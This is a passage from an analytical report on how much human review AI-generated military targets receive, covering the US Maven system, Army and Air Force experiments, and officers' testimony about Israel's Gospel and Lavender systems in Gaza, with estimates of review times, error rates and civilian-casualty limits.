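The greatest difference between civilian and military review may be what happens after a mistake. Van Terheyden received a letter with a doctor's name on it and could appeal. Cigna expected only about 5 percent of people to appeal, so even its reviewers would seldom have learned of their errors. The family of someone killed in a strike receives no such letter and usually has no way to find out whether software nominated the target. Unless an investigation finds the mistake, the officer who approved the wrong house will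 record a success and review the next target as if that approval had been correct.

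## Review in US exercises and staff experiments

In an exercise, the organizers know what every target really is, so officers can learn when they have approved a wrong one. This makes exercises a good place to measure how many of a machine's errors reviewers catch. Most published results from US exercises, however, concern speed, staffing and the quality of the software's output.

### What a Maven user sees and clicks

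The version of Maven Smart System at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. Sources for such a system can include drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Maven shows its users a map with yellow boxes around possible targets and blue boxes for friendly forces and places the military must not strike. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson explains in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* that Drew Cukor, the program's founder, had wanted a white dot that a user could click to get the coordinates and attack (Bateman and Manson, 2026).

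An analyst looks at the object in a yellow box and accepts or rejects Maven's label. If the object seems worth attacking, it goes onto a list, where an authorized person approves or rejects it and sets its priority. Maven ranks the units that could strike it, and a user picks one. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that once a person approves, Maven can send the target information and the firing order directly to an artillery unit's own system. Analysts later record the damage in Maven. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described selecting a target as "Left click, right click, left click" at a demonstration in March 2026.

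A person can click to accept a label, approve a target, choose a weapon or order a strike. Accepting a label only means agreeing that the object is, say, a tank, not that the tank is a lawful target or that no civilians are sheltering behind it. A figure for "approvals per hour" is hard to interpret without knowing which of these clicks it counts.

Probasco (2024) notes in *Building the Tech Coalition* that what Maven displays also varies with the user's role and security clearance. This is a sensible way to protect secrets, but a commander's screen may therefore lack something an analyst used to identify the target.

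Before Maven, Stanley said, staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that people used to take part at six points in the Maven developers' version of the decision cycle. Based on Manson's reporting in 2023 and 2024, computers were replacing them at three of these points and leaving a person to supervise at one. How much review this removed depends on what those people had been doing. Staff who had to look up each building before passing it on might have noticed that one was a school, while those who only retyped coordinates probably caught few bad targets and introduced some errors of their own.

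People can check the objects that the software marks with yellow boxes, but they can hardly check the rest of the imagery. In 2022 an executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. If the software fails to mark a missile launcher, or a crowd next to one, a reviewer is unlikely to find it in the raw images. Even careful review of the marked objects would therefore miss most of what the software failed to mark.

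### Twenty people and the work of 2,000

The XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that deploys at short notice, refined Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers look for possible targets, identify and locate them, filter out those they cannot lawfully attack, rank the rest and assign them to units that fire on them. The exercises begin with basic simulations and build up to live fire at practice targets.

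The Corps' first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well. By 2022, about 20 people could match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had relied on more than 2,000 people and that many regard as the most efficient in US military history. Probasco studied the exercises for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET researchers interviewed participants and watched one exercise in June 2023.

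The two numbers may not be comparable, because Probasco's 2,000 are the staff who supported the 2003 cell, while the 20 are the members of the Corps' cell. Maven also needed people outside that cell, including programmers at at least 21 companies, some of whom sat beside the soldiers during exercises. The labor saving was probably less than a hundredfold, though still very large.

Cukor's estimate that staff spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it gives a rough way to check whether each target got less human attention. Three percent of 2,000 people's time equals 60 people analyzing full-time. Twenty people who did nothing but analyze would provide a third of that. Cukor was speaking loosely and not about this cell, so the exact fraction doesn't mean much. But the calculation shows that a staff can lose a lot of its capacity for review even if nearly all the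 work the software took over was clerical.

The comparison with 2003 covers performance and staffing, but not how many wrong nominations either cell approved. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the Corps and championed the project, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting. A contractor also tested the software continuously. Those tests could show how often the algorithms were wrong, but measuring how often the soldiers noticed would require a different test, in which soldiers reviewed errors already known to the testers.

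These exercises provide some evidence of real review. Soldiers noticed when changing weather made an algorithm less accurate and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched off algorithms when their accuracy fell. They evidently had the skill to recognize a problem and the authority to act on it, which Cigna's doctors either lacked or didn't use. But a general decline in accuracy is easier to notice than a single convincing decoy, because it produces many visible mistakes, while the decoy produces only one that may look like a correct detection.

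It is also unclear whether newer users would do the same. By early 2026 every US combatant command, the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as space, had Maven licenses. At a conference covered in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), a Pentagon official said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. About half or more of the September users had therefore used Maven for less than nine months. Most of them will not approve targets, but those who do may never have seen the software fail, and few can have an engineer working beside them.

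### From targets per hour to seconds per target

Army leaders hope to do much more than match 2003. Probasco reports that their goal is 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes the aim as helping "a commander" process that many. The exercises have not shown that anyone can do this well.

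The time per decision depends on how many people share the work. If all 20 members of the cell review, and each decision goes to one of them, each member has 72 seconds per decision. But some of the 20 will be busy finding ammunition, clearing airspace or talking to other units. If five people review, each has 18 seconds per decision. If one commander must approve everything, that commander has 3.6 seconds per decision.

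The goal looks more achievable if dismissals count toward it. Suppose, for illustration, that 800 of the 1,000 items are obviously not worth attacking and take 10 seconds each to dismiss. Twenty reviewers would then have 5 minutes and 20 seconds for each of the remaining 200, and five reviewers would have 50 seconds. A single commander who saw only those 200 would have 18 seconds for each. These times depend heavily on the 800 being obvious. If each dismissal took a minute because reviewers had to tell burned-out tanks from working ones, five reviewers couldn't finish the dismissals.

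Manson reported in Bloomberg in 2024 that an operator could approve about 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. If the operator spent the whole hour approving targets, the average time per target fell from 2 minutes to 45 seconds.

| Rate | Who reviews (assumed) | Average time per item |
|---|---|---|
| 30 targets an hour, without Maven | One operator | 2 minutes |
| 80 targets an hour, with Maven | One operator | 45 seconds |
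| 1,000 decisions an hour (goal) | All 20 people, one per item | 72 seconds |
| 1,000 decisions an hour (goal) | 5 of the 20, one per item | 18 seconds |
| 1,000 decisions an hour (goal) | One commander sees every item | 3.6 seconds |

A drop from 2 minutes to 45 seconds per target doesn't necessarily mean less review. The operator used to do some clerical work for each target, such as copying coordinates from one program to another. The operator had more time than before to look at each target if Maven removed more than 75 seconds of this work, and less time if it removed less. The hourly rates alone don't show which happened, but timing what the operator did with each target would.

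Manson also describes an Army artillery targeter who was skeptical of the software at first but came to trust it, and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared (GZERO Media, 2026). The targeter could see little of why the software had flagged them. This sounds very much like rubber-stamping, but it is one person's experience, reported second hand. The labels may all have been correct, and someone else may have checked the targets afterwards.

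In accuracy tests from the same period, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and the Corps' human analysts 84 percent, which suggests that an operator's judgment was well worth having. Maven had trained largely on desert images and did worse elsewhere. If the percentages refer to the share of labels that are correct, an operator who stayed as accurate as the analysts while making 80 identifications an hour would make about 13 mistakes in that hour, and one who accepted every Maven label would make about 32. Finding out where a real operator falls between these numbers would require measuring the accuracy of a person using Maven at 45 seconds per target.

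The percentages could instead refer to the share of tanks in an image that the software found. In that case, 40 of every 100 tanks would never have appeared in a yellow box, and reviewing the other 60 carefully would not have helped the operator find them. The figures are also old, and CSIS reports that Maven has improved dramatically since.

### Plans in eight seconds

The Air Force has tested machine-made plans in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. It held three in Las Vegas in 2025. The first took place in April, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. The Air Force claimed that software made planning seven times faster in that first experiment, with no more mistakes than people made unaided (Breaking Defense, *Air Force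 AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025).

DASH 2, held that summer, focused on choosing the best available weapon to destroy a target that someone had already identified. Six company teams and one military team watched battle management crews work without software, then had two weeks to write tools for the crews. The final demonstrations compared the speed, number and quality of solutions from people working with and without the tools.

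The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software answered in less than ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people did, and was about as accurate. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force was more cautious when he spoke to reporters that September. He confirmed that the software was far faster, but said its plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as not using the right kind of sensor for the weather. Claude expected a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. He also thought developers could reduce the errors with more time, since the two weeks they had were too short to build in all the necessary checks.

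Claude's remarks are compatible with the official results, because software can be as accurate as people and still produce many bad plans if people also produce many. The type of error he described is harder for a reviewer to catch than an obvious one, such as sending tanks on an air mission. To reject a plan with the wrong sensor, a reviewer has to know what the sensor can do, check the forecast and think to compare them.

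Checking machine-made plans takes up much of the time the software saves. In one test, software produced ten plans in eight seconds, making it about 400 times faster per plan than people, who took 5.3 minutes for each. If an officer needs 2 minutes to check each machine-made plan, and people check their own plans as they write them, ten checked plans take just over 20 minutes, and the software is only about two and a half times faster per plan. If each check takes 5 minutes, the advantage almost disappears.

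A commander needs one good plan per problem and perhaps a couple of alternatives, so nobody needs to check all 6,000 solutions, which amount to about 300 for each problem. Reading them all at a minute each would take one person 100 hours. If an officer checks only the three highest-ranked options for each of 20 problems at 2 minutes each, the work takes two hours, whether the software generated 60 options or 6,000. Generating the extra 5,940 is useful only if the software's ranking then puts better plans in the top three.

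### How the Air Force judged the plans

DASH 3, in September 2025, produced the best results. American, Canadian and British operators worked with tools from seven teams on more complex plans, which could combine bombers, refueling, cyber operations and the suppression of air defenses. The software took less than a minute, while people took around 19 minutes. The best software scored 97 percent for viable plans, compared with 48 percent for people.

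This is strong evidence that the software was good at the task, but it probably overstates the gap between software and human crews. The 97 percent comes from the best tools, while the 48 percent appears to be typical of the crews. It would be fairer to compare the best with the best or the average with the average. The U.S. Air Force account also leaves out who judged the plans, what counted as viable and whether the judges knew which plans came from software. The result is impressive if the judges were experienced officers who didn't know, but a high score would be much less surprising if a program checked the plans against the same rules the developers had used.

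Another reason for caution is that the simulation could not fully represent weather, so people introduced effects such as closed airfields by hand. Claude's example of a subtle error in DASH 2 was a sensor unsuited to the weather. The best DASH 3 tools may have been better at avoiding such mistakes, or the test may have contained few opportunities to make them. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts DASH 3, in which the Air Force observed no hallucinations, with earlier tests in which planning software made subtle errors. But a plan can be unworkable without containing anything invented, and 3 percent of the best tools' plans still failed.

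First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point to build on. If operators built on the outputs throughout, they had to read the plans to finish them, and so did more than accept or reject them. Nguyen was skeptical at first but came to trust the software more, which is reasonable after seeing good results. However, the artillery targeter who ended up clicking "accept" repeatedly also came to trust the software more, so growing trust is a poor measure of how well a team of people and software works.

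Both viability figures describe plans as the software or the people wrote them. To measure review, the Air Force would also need to know what share of the plans operators approved were bad. If 30 percent of the software's plans are bad and 30 percent of the approved plans are too, the operators have not reduced the share of bad plans, even if they changed many details. If only 5 percent of the approved plans are bad, they have rejected or fixed most of the bad ones. Researchers collected data on the DASH 2 operators' performance and workload, so they may be able to make this comparison, but the published results concern speed, the number of options and the quality of plans.

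The organizers could fairly easily add a test with planted errors. They could give some valid plans the wrong sensor or too little fuel, then count how many of these flawed plans the operators approved. Running the test with 5 plans an hour and again with 50 would show whether operators miss more errors when they are busy. The errors would endanger no one because nobody flies the plans.

Reviewers can be stricter with plans than with many other recommendations. When software can write ten more plans in eight seconds, wrongly rejecting a good one does very little harm, although a commander who wrongly rejects the only plan may lose the chance to attack. An officer who has any doubt about a plan should usually ask for another, provided that the software doesn't repeat the mistake in every version.

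### Language models in the same software

Maven originally relied mainly on computer vision and later added language models. According to CSIS, an official told Manson that computer vision had increased targeting speed tenfold and language models another fivefold. GZERO Media describes the fivefold increase as a rise from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day. If one person were on duty around the clock to approve every target, the average time for each would fall from 86 seconds to 17. However, these figures describe what the system can process, and commanders need not approve or attack everything it produces.

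Language models can also make recommendations harder to check. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that the models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret what an enemy intends. An analyst can check the label "tank" by looking at one picture, but checking a claim that twelve vehicles are preparing to attack might require a week of their movements and some knowledge of how that enemy usually behaves. In the laboratory research, people were more likely to follow wrong advice when checking it meant putting several facts together.

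Palantir has published demonstrations of how AI might recommend military actions. In a 2023 video, a fictional analyst asks an AI assistant about the battlefield, receives several courses of action and uses the same screen to proceed with one. In an example published in March 2026, an AI agent in Maven receives detections from drones and recommends next steps. Companies stage such demonstrations to show their software working, so the demonstrations do not test whether a user would notice a failure.

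The Air Force planned more DASH experiments for 2026. It is particularly wary of language models not trained on military jargon and acronyms, because they could misinterpret an order. Manson mentions having the model check its answer before showing it to the user as one possible safeguard. This may catch slips, but a model that has misinterpreted an acronym will probably do so again when it checks.

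### The commanders' case for speed

Commanders argue that software frees their staffs to use judgment. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, said in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that his forces often left information unused because they had too few analysts. He supports using AI to help select targets because it can go through far more data than people can. This is a good argument, because an unread report might have shown that a building was full of civilians, and even a careful reviewer who never received it would approve the strike.

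Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco similarly argue that if software can schedule ammunition deliveries in minutes, officers can use the hours they save to respond faster, or to review the plan and explore alternatives. But they also expect commands to need fewer people and to move those no longer needed to other work. In the exercise that made Maven famous, most of the saving took the form of a smaller staff.

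Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguishes AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets from AI that controls it. The distinction is useful in law and software design, but software that only recommends can still determine the outcome if reviewers never reject a recommendation. Manson argues that the promise of a human decision is not enough, and that the public also needs to know how long the person had to decide and whether they would doubt the machine before doubting themselves.

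Maven could supply some of this information. According to Manson, it tags every piece of data so that investigators can trace what happened. If the tags include when a target appeared on an approver's screen and when the approver clicked, a command could calculate review times and override rates for every exercise since it began using the software. It could also see which evidence the approver opened before clicking. If officers who used to spend 2 minutes on clerical work and judgment combined now spend 45 seconds studying the images, the commanders are right about where the time went, but if they spend 4 seconds and open nothing, the saved time has gone into approving more targets.

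## Testimony from Israeli officers about target approval in Gaza

Maven's data tags could show how long American officers look at a target before approving it. For Gaza, outsiders have had to rely mostly on what Israeli officers tell journalists, usually anonymously. One of those officers gave the best-known figure for review time in war, 20 seconds per target. The officer was describing one check on one class of target, early in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023, but people often quote the figure as the time the Israeli military spent on each strike.

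### Gospel, Lavender and the growth in targets

Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phone numbers can raise the rating. The two systems' roles partly overlap, because Gospel also recommends attacks on the homes of suspected militants. *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024) describes Gospel as umbrella software that draws on the results of many other programs.

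The common claim that Gospel raised the number of new targets in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day comes from Aviv Kochavi, who spoke to the Israeli news site Ynet shortly after retiring as head of the military. The Jewish Press (2024) dates the interview to June 30, 2023. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* quotes him as saying that the military had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new machine produced 100 every day during the 11-day war of May 2021.

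Kochavi was therefore comparing slow years with a war, when new intelligence arrives every day and more people work on it. The unit that ran the software had hundreds of officers and soldiers. His numbers amount to a 730-fold increase, but the software can't have caused all of it. He also strongly supported military AI, and did not say how thoroughly anyone had checked the 100 daily targets.

Strike counts better indicate the workload in 2023. The military said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 429 a day. In the 51-day war in 2014, it attacked at most 6,231, or 122 a day. Intelligence officers told +972 that the air force had run out of worthwhile targets after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. In 2023, according to Dwoskin, Gospel refilled the target list when it ran low.

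A member of the targeting unit told +972 that the staff worked from a checklist, had no time to study a target in depth, and felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. A former intelligence officer said that a person looks at each target before an attack but does not need to spend long on it. Neither gave a specific length of time.

### The 20-second check

For *‘Lavender’*, an investigation published in April 2024 by +972 and the Israeli news site Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets.

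The officers said that before the war, the military bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer had to cross-check the evidence of the person's rank, find the address and establish when he was home. After October 7, the military extended the practice to every member of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Nobody had routinely tracked the junior members, so officers used Lavender to find them.

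Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that this was the peak, and that the total changed with the threshold score the military chose. The figure is the number of people listed, not the number of strikes. The military denies that any such kill list existed.

The officers said that about two weeks into the war, the military approved the automatic use of Lavender's list. From then on, staff had to treat a high score much like an order, and did not have to look at the raw intelligence or find out why the software had marked someone. They checked only that the person was male, since the military wings have no women. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each person, did dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Abraham's other sources also described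 checking that the person was male, but only B. seems to have given the figure of 20 seconds.

The check could catch a woman on the list, but not a man listed by mistake. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Any of these men would have passed the check, so *d* in the override-rate formula was close to zero for wrongly marked men. It would have stayed close to zero even if the officer had spent ten minutes listening to the voice.

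### Where the 10 percent error rate came from

Before approving Lavender's automatic use, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and concluded that it was right about 90 percent of the time. A random sample of 300 has a margin of error of only about 3.4 percentage points, so chance is not the main weakness of this estimate.

A bigger problem is that the staff were checking whether a person was affiliated with Hamas, and the officers disagreed about what that meant. One officer who had worked with Lavender's developers said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Checking the sample also could not show whether a man would still have the same phone on the night of the strike.

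The result also applied only to the threshold in use at the time. B. said that on days when targets ran short, the military attacked people with lower scores, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative included police officers and civil defense workers. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, according to +972. Even if all of them had been among the 37,000 people on Lavender's longest list, the other 7,000 (19 percent) would not have been members. Some may have belonged to Islamic Jihad, but the 10 percent figure probably understates the errors on that list.

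The officers' accounts differ slightly on timing. The approval came about two weeks into the war, but an officer called E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. Another said that the military put everyone Lavender had marked into its tracking software a few weeks later, once ground troops had entered Gaza. The practice had stopped by April 2024, partly because of American pressure and, according to E., mainly to save bombs. The 20-second account therefore applies only to suspected junior militants during some part of the war's early months. One officer said that verification was still worth the time when the target was a senior commander.

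### What happened after the check

B. said that even after a target passed the male check, permission to bomb still depended on an examination of collateral damage. The 20 seconds are the review time for one approval step, and others followed.

| Step for a suspected junior militant | What the officers described | Mistake it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the person | About 20 seconds to confirm that the target was male | A woman on the list |
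| Finding him | Tracking software alerted an officer when he seemed to enter his family's home | A target who was away |
| Estimating civilian deaths | Software estimated how many people were in the house | More civilians than the limit allowed |
| Choosing a weapon | Usually an unguided bomb | A building too tall for a cheap bomb to destroy |
| Checking the result | Usually only a report that the building had come down | A bomb that missed |

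No one had to check again at these later steps whether the man was a militant. If a target had given his phone to his brother, the tracking software might repeat the original mistake and follow the brother home.

The estimate of civilian deaths started from the number of people who had lived in the house before the war. The software reduced this by the share of the neighborhood that had supposedly left, so a house with 10 residents was counted as having 5 if half the neighborhood had gone. To save time, officers no longer watched the house to see who was there.

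Dwoskin describes a similar method, which one unit used for about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts used the phones connecting to a nearby tower to estimate how many people were in a district, then divided that estimate by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25 percent or less, a building could go to a commander for a decision. The method did not account for phones with dead batteries or children without phones.

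Even a perfect count of the district would not have shown which buildings people were in. Suppose it has 20 buildings with 50 residents each, and 250 of the 1,000 people have stayed. Average occupancy is 25 percent, so all 20 buildings pass. But if those 250 people are sheltering in five buildings, 50 in each, a strike on one of them puts 50 people at risk, while the software would estimate 12 or 13.

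Sometimes hours passed between finding a target and bombing him. One officer described a man who was at home at 8 p.m. but had taken his family to another house by the time the air force struck at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were in the building that was bombed. In earlier wars, intelligence staff checked whether a strike had killed the target and how many civilians had died. Abraham's sources said the military dropped this check for junior militants, so a reviewer who had approved the wrong man would probably never have found out.

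### How many civilian deaths the rules allowed

*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reports that at 1 p.m. on October 7, the military's leadership issued an order that let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in each airstrike. Kingsley and other New York Times reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. Abraham's sources gave similar limits of 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant, and said the military sometimes accepted more than 100 for a battalion or brigade commander.

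These limits were very high by earlier standards. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told Dwoskin that in 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant. Abraham quotes Peter Gersten, an American general in the campaign against Islamic State, as saying that the US limit for a low-level commander was typically zero. Gersten needed special permission from the head of Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

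B. said that after the first week the limit on civilian deaths fell from 15 to 5, which made attacks difficult because striking a whole family at home would exceed it. The military then raised the limit again. Checking estimated deaths against the limit seems to have stopped some strikes, at least while the limit was 5, so the check was more than a formality even though the estimates were unreliable. Officers have much less reason to stop a strike when the limit is 20.

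The military told the New York Times that it had changed its rules of engagement but had consistently used lawful methods, as The Forward reports.

### The military's reply

In a statement to the Guardian about the Lavender allegations, the Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It said its information systems are merely tools for analysts, who must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's directives. It described the software in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants it could attack.

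The IDF also said that its procedures require it to assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target individually, rather than by category. It said that commanders judge a strike on the information available beforehand, and that the military does not attack when the expected harm is excessive. It also said that most of its munitions were precision-guided, that trained pilots release the unguided ones with the help of onboard systems, and that it investigates exceptional incidents. It accused Hamas of using civilians as human shields, and rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

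Much of this reply concerns what the rules required, while the officers described what people did. A directive could have required an independent examination that nobody carried out. The statement about guided munitions is also compatible with the officers' testimony, because they said that the military used unguided bombs for junior militants. But the two accounts contradict each other on whether the military told its staff to accept Lavender's list without an independent examination, and on whether it set general limits on civilian deaths for a whole class of targets.

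The IDF's denial that Israel uses software to predict who is a militant is hard to accept. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by the head of the AI center in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The officer described software that finds people who resemble known militants, and said his unit ranks the results and sets a threshold. Three people told Dwoskin that Lavender scores people this way. The IDF may mean that a score does not count as an identification until an analyst confirms it, in which case the amount of human review depends on what the analysts did to confirm the scores.

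### What the Washington Post found

In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues call the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike "likely incorrect", and cite Dwoskin's investigation for the Washington Post. The investigation's full text, which the NZ Herald republished, does not support a conclusion that strong.

Dwoskin interviewed more than a dozen people who knew the systems. Early in the war, about 300 soldiers staffed the target center around the clock. Many of the analysts had to vet recommendations from Gospel and Lavender, and the vetting took between three minutes and five hours. This is good evidence that Israeli reviewers often had much longer than 20 seconds. An intelligence official said that an officer must sign off on every recommendation.

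But Dwoskin also reports that vetting sometimes almost disappeared. Before the war, analysts had to confirm a finding with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate the target. At the start of the war, the military began requiring only one piece of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, down from two. One person said that at certain times the only confirmation required was that the target was male. The same person found it acceptable to halve the checking in wartime, but complained that "they sometimes cut all the work". A soldier said that in some cases poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without confirming Lavender's predictions.

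Dwoskin's report therefore supports Abraham's account of the male check but neither confirms nor refutes his 20-second figure. It gives no average vetting time, and an average could mislead. If nine in ten vettings took 3 minutes and the tenth took 5 hours, the average would be about 33 minutes, even though most targets got only 3.

The two investigations are compatible if practice varied between units, weeks and classes of target. Kahn and colleagues rightly reject the idea that an entire strike decision took seconds, but Abraham's sources did not claim that either. They also have good reason to emphasize the level of confidence that commanders accepted. However, they attribute that level to Israel's "established rules of engagement", although the military had loosened those rules on the first day of the war.

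Some of Dwoskin's other findings bear on whether a longer review would have been better. Analysts could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it, but senior commanders received reports that did not distinguish an algorithm's findings from those of human sources. The commanders therefore could not tell which findings needed more checking. An internal audit had also found that some Arabic-language software misinterpreted key slang. Unit 8200 had been cutting its Arabic specialists, who were best placed to notice such mistakes.

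In some cases, soldiers rechecked a person's identity before a strike. They obtained photographs of people inside their homes and used facial recognition to compare them with pictures of Hamas members in Lavender's database. This could have caught a misidentification like that of the brother with the borrowed phone, but it could not show whether the man in the database was still an active member, which worried some of the soldiers.

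### Newer testimony and the limits of anonymity

In September 2026, Abraham and his co-director Rachel Szor released the documentary *NAZA*, named after the Israeli military's acronym for collateral damage. It is based on testimony from 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel and on earlier investigative reporting, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). Abraham and Szor (2026) argue in *‘NAZA’* that the killing of civilians was calculated and intentional. Israel says it made great efforts to avoid civilian casualties, according to the Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list's *Procurila šokantna svjedočanstva izraelskih obavještajaca o tajnim sustavima za likvidacije* (2026).

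Twenty-four witnesses are stronger evidence than six, but the two groups may overlap, and the same journalist worked on both projects. Readers also cannot tell whether the person who told Dwoskin about the male check was one of Abraham's officers. Adding the published counts may therefore overstate the number of independent witnesses by an unknown amount.

The officers have reason to stay anonymous. One of Dwoskin's sources pointed out that describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel. By December 2026, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was demanding criminal indictments over the film, according to the partisan website Refusenik's *Israeli Whistleblowers Expose the Machinery of Algorithmic Slaughter* (2026).

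Their testimony is also credible in some respects. B. described conduct of his own that reflected badly on him. He and another officer also partly defended the system, which people who only wanted to discredit it would be unlikely to do. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The other officer argued that the military has to accept the machine's errors because there is no time in war to investigate every junior militant.

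Such testimony is good evidence that a practice existed, especially when officers who spoke to different reporters describe the same odd detail, such as checking only that the target was male. It is poor evidence of how common the practice was, because B. was estimating from memory and officers troubled by what they had done may have been more willing to talk than those who spent an hour on each file.

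Outside investigators have had similar difficulty. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the Israeli military's digital tools in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, but this finding does not show how long anyone spent checking them. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judged that the military had used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but cautioned that nobody could fully assess the reports without access to the systems.

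### Over-trust, workload or an order

Some of the testimony suggests that officers trusted Lavender too much. B. said that they made more checks at first and relied on the system once it seemed to be right most of the time, much as people in laboratory experiments stop looking for errors that rarely occur. They may also have trusted the 90 percent figure too much after the threshold changed. But they knew that the software made mistakes. One officer said that even if you didn't know whether the machine was right about a person, "you know that statistically it's fine". He was accepting a known risk of killing the wrong people, which is different from believing that the machine was right.

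Workload must have mattered too, since the military could not have investigated tens of thousands of people the way it used to investigate a few dozen. But workload does not fully explain why B. spent only 20 seconds on each person. If his "dozens" meant 60 people a day, his checks took 20 minutes in total. He presumably had other work, but an officer who spent eight hours on checks could have given each person 8 minutes.

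If the 300 soldiers at the target center worked in three shifts, 100 would have been on duty at any moment. Had they all vetted people on Lavender's list, they could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 people and finished in about 15 days. In reality, it would have taken longer because they also had to handle Gospel's targets, and an hour may be too little to establish that someone is a militant. Still, commanders could have allowed far more than 20 seconds per review if they had been willing to wait a few weeks or attack fewer people.

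Commanders seem to have pressed officers to add targets to the queue even though reviewers were overloaded. B. said that his superiors shouted at the staff to bring them more targets. Another officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking software on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

The pressure may have started with Prime Minister Netanyahu. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, retells an account from the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth in which the chief of staff told the cabinet, about 48 hours into the war, that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. When told that the military did not have that many approved targets, he replied that he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. This is a secondhand story in an essay that accuses Israel of genocide,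 but it fits what the officers said about their superiors.

An instruction to accept the list therefore explains the testimony best. According to Abraham's sources, the military ran a test, judged an error rate of about 10 percent acceptable, and told its staff that they did not need to look further. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch similarly says that people decide how the military uses such software. Such an instruction would also explain how Israeli personnel could be skeptical of machine advice in Shandler's experiments and still approve it in the war. It is unclear how much freedom they had. The officers said that nobody required them to look at the raw intelligence, but they did not say that anyone forbade it or describe what happened to a colleague who refused a target.

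Better identity checks would have prevented only a small part of the harm if the limits on civilian deaths had stayed the same. One of the officers Abraham interviewed gave the example of a militant at home with 10 civilians. If 100 such strikes killed everyone in the houses and 10 of the targets were not militants, 90 militants and 1,010 civilians would die. A perfect review would stop the 10 mistaken strikes and save 110 civilians, but the other 90 strikes would still kill 900. A limit of 5 civilians per strike would rule out all 100 strikes if the estimates of civilian deaths were accurate.

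The software still mattered, because without Lavender the military would not have had tens of thousands of names, and high limits would have applied to far fewer strikes. Ben Daniel argues that the software made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. A more careful reviewer might have removed some names from the list, but would have had no grounds under these rules to object to its length.

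### What the military's own records could settle

If the software recorded approval times, the military could work out how common 20-second reviews were. A sudden drop in review time about two weeks into the war, when the military reportedly approved automatic use, would suggest that officers were following an order. Longer reviews on quiet days would suggest that workload had shortened the others. If reviews stayed short on quiet days in units whose rules still required a full examination, over-trust in the software or indifference would be a more likely cause.

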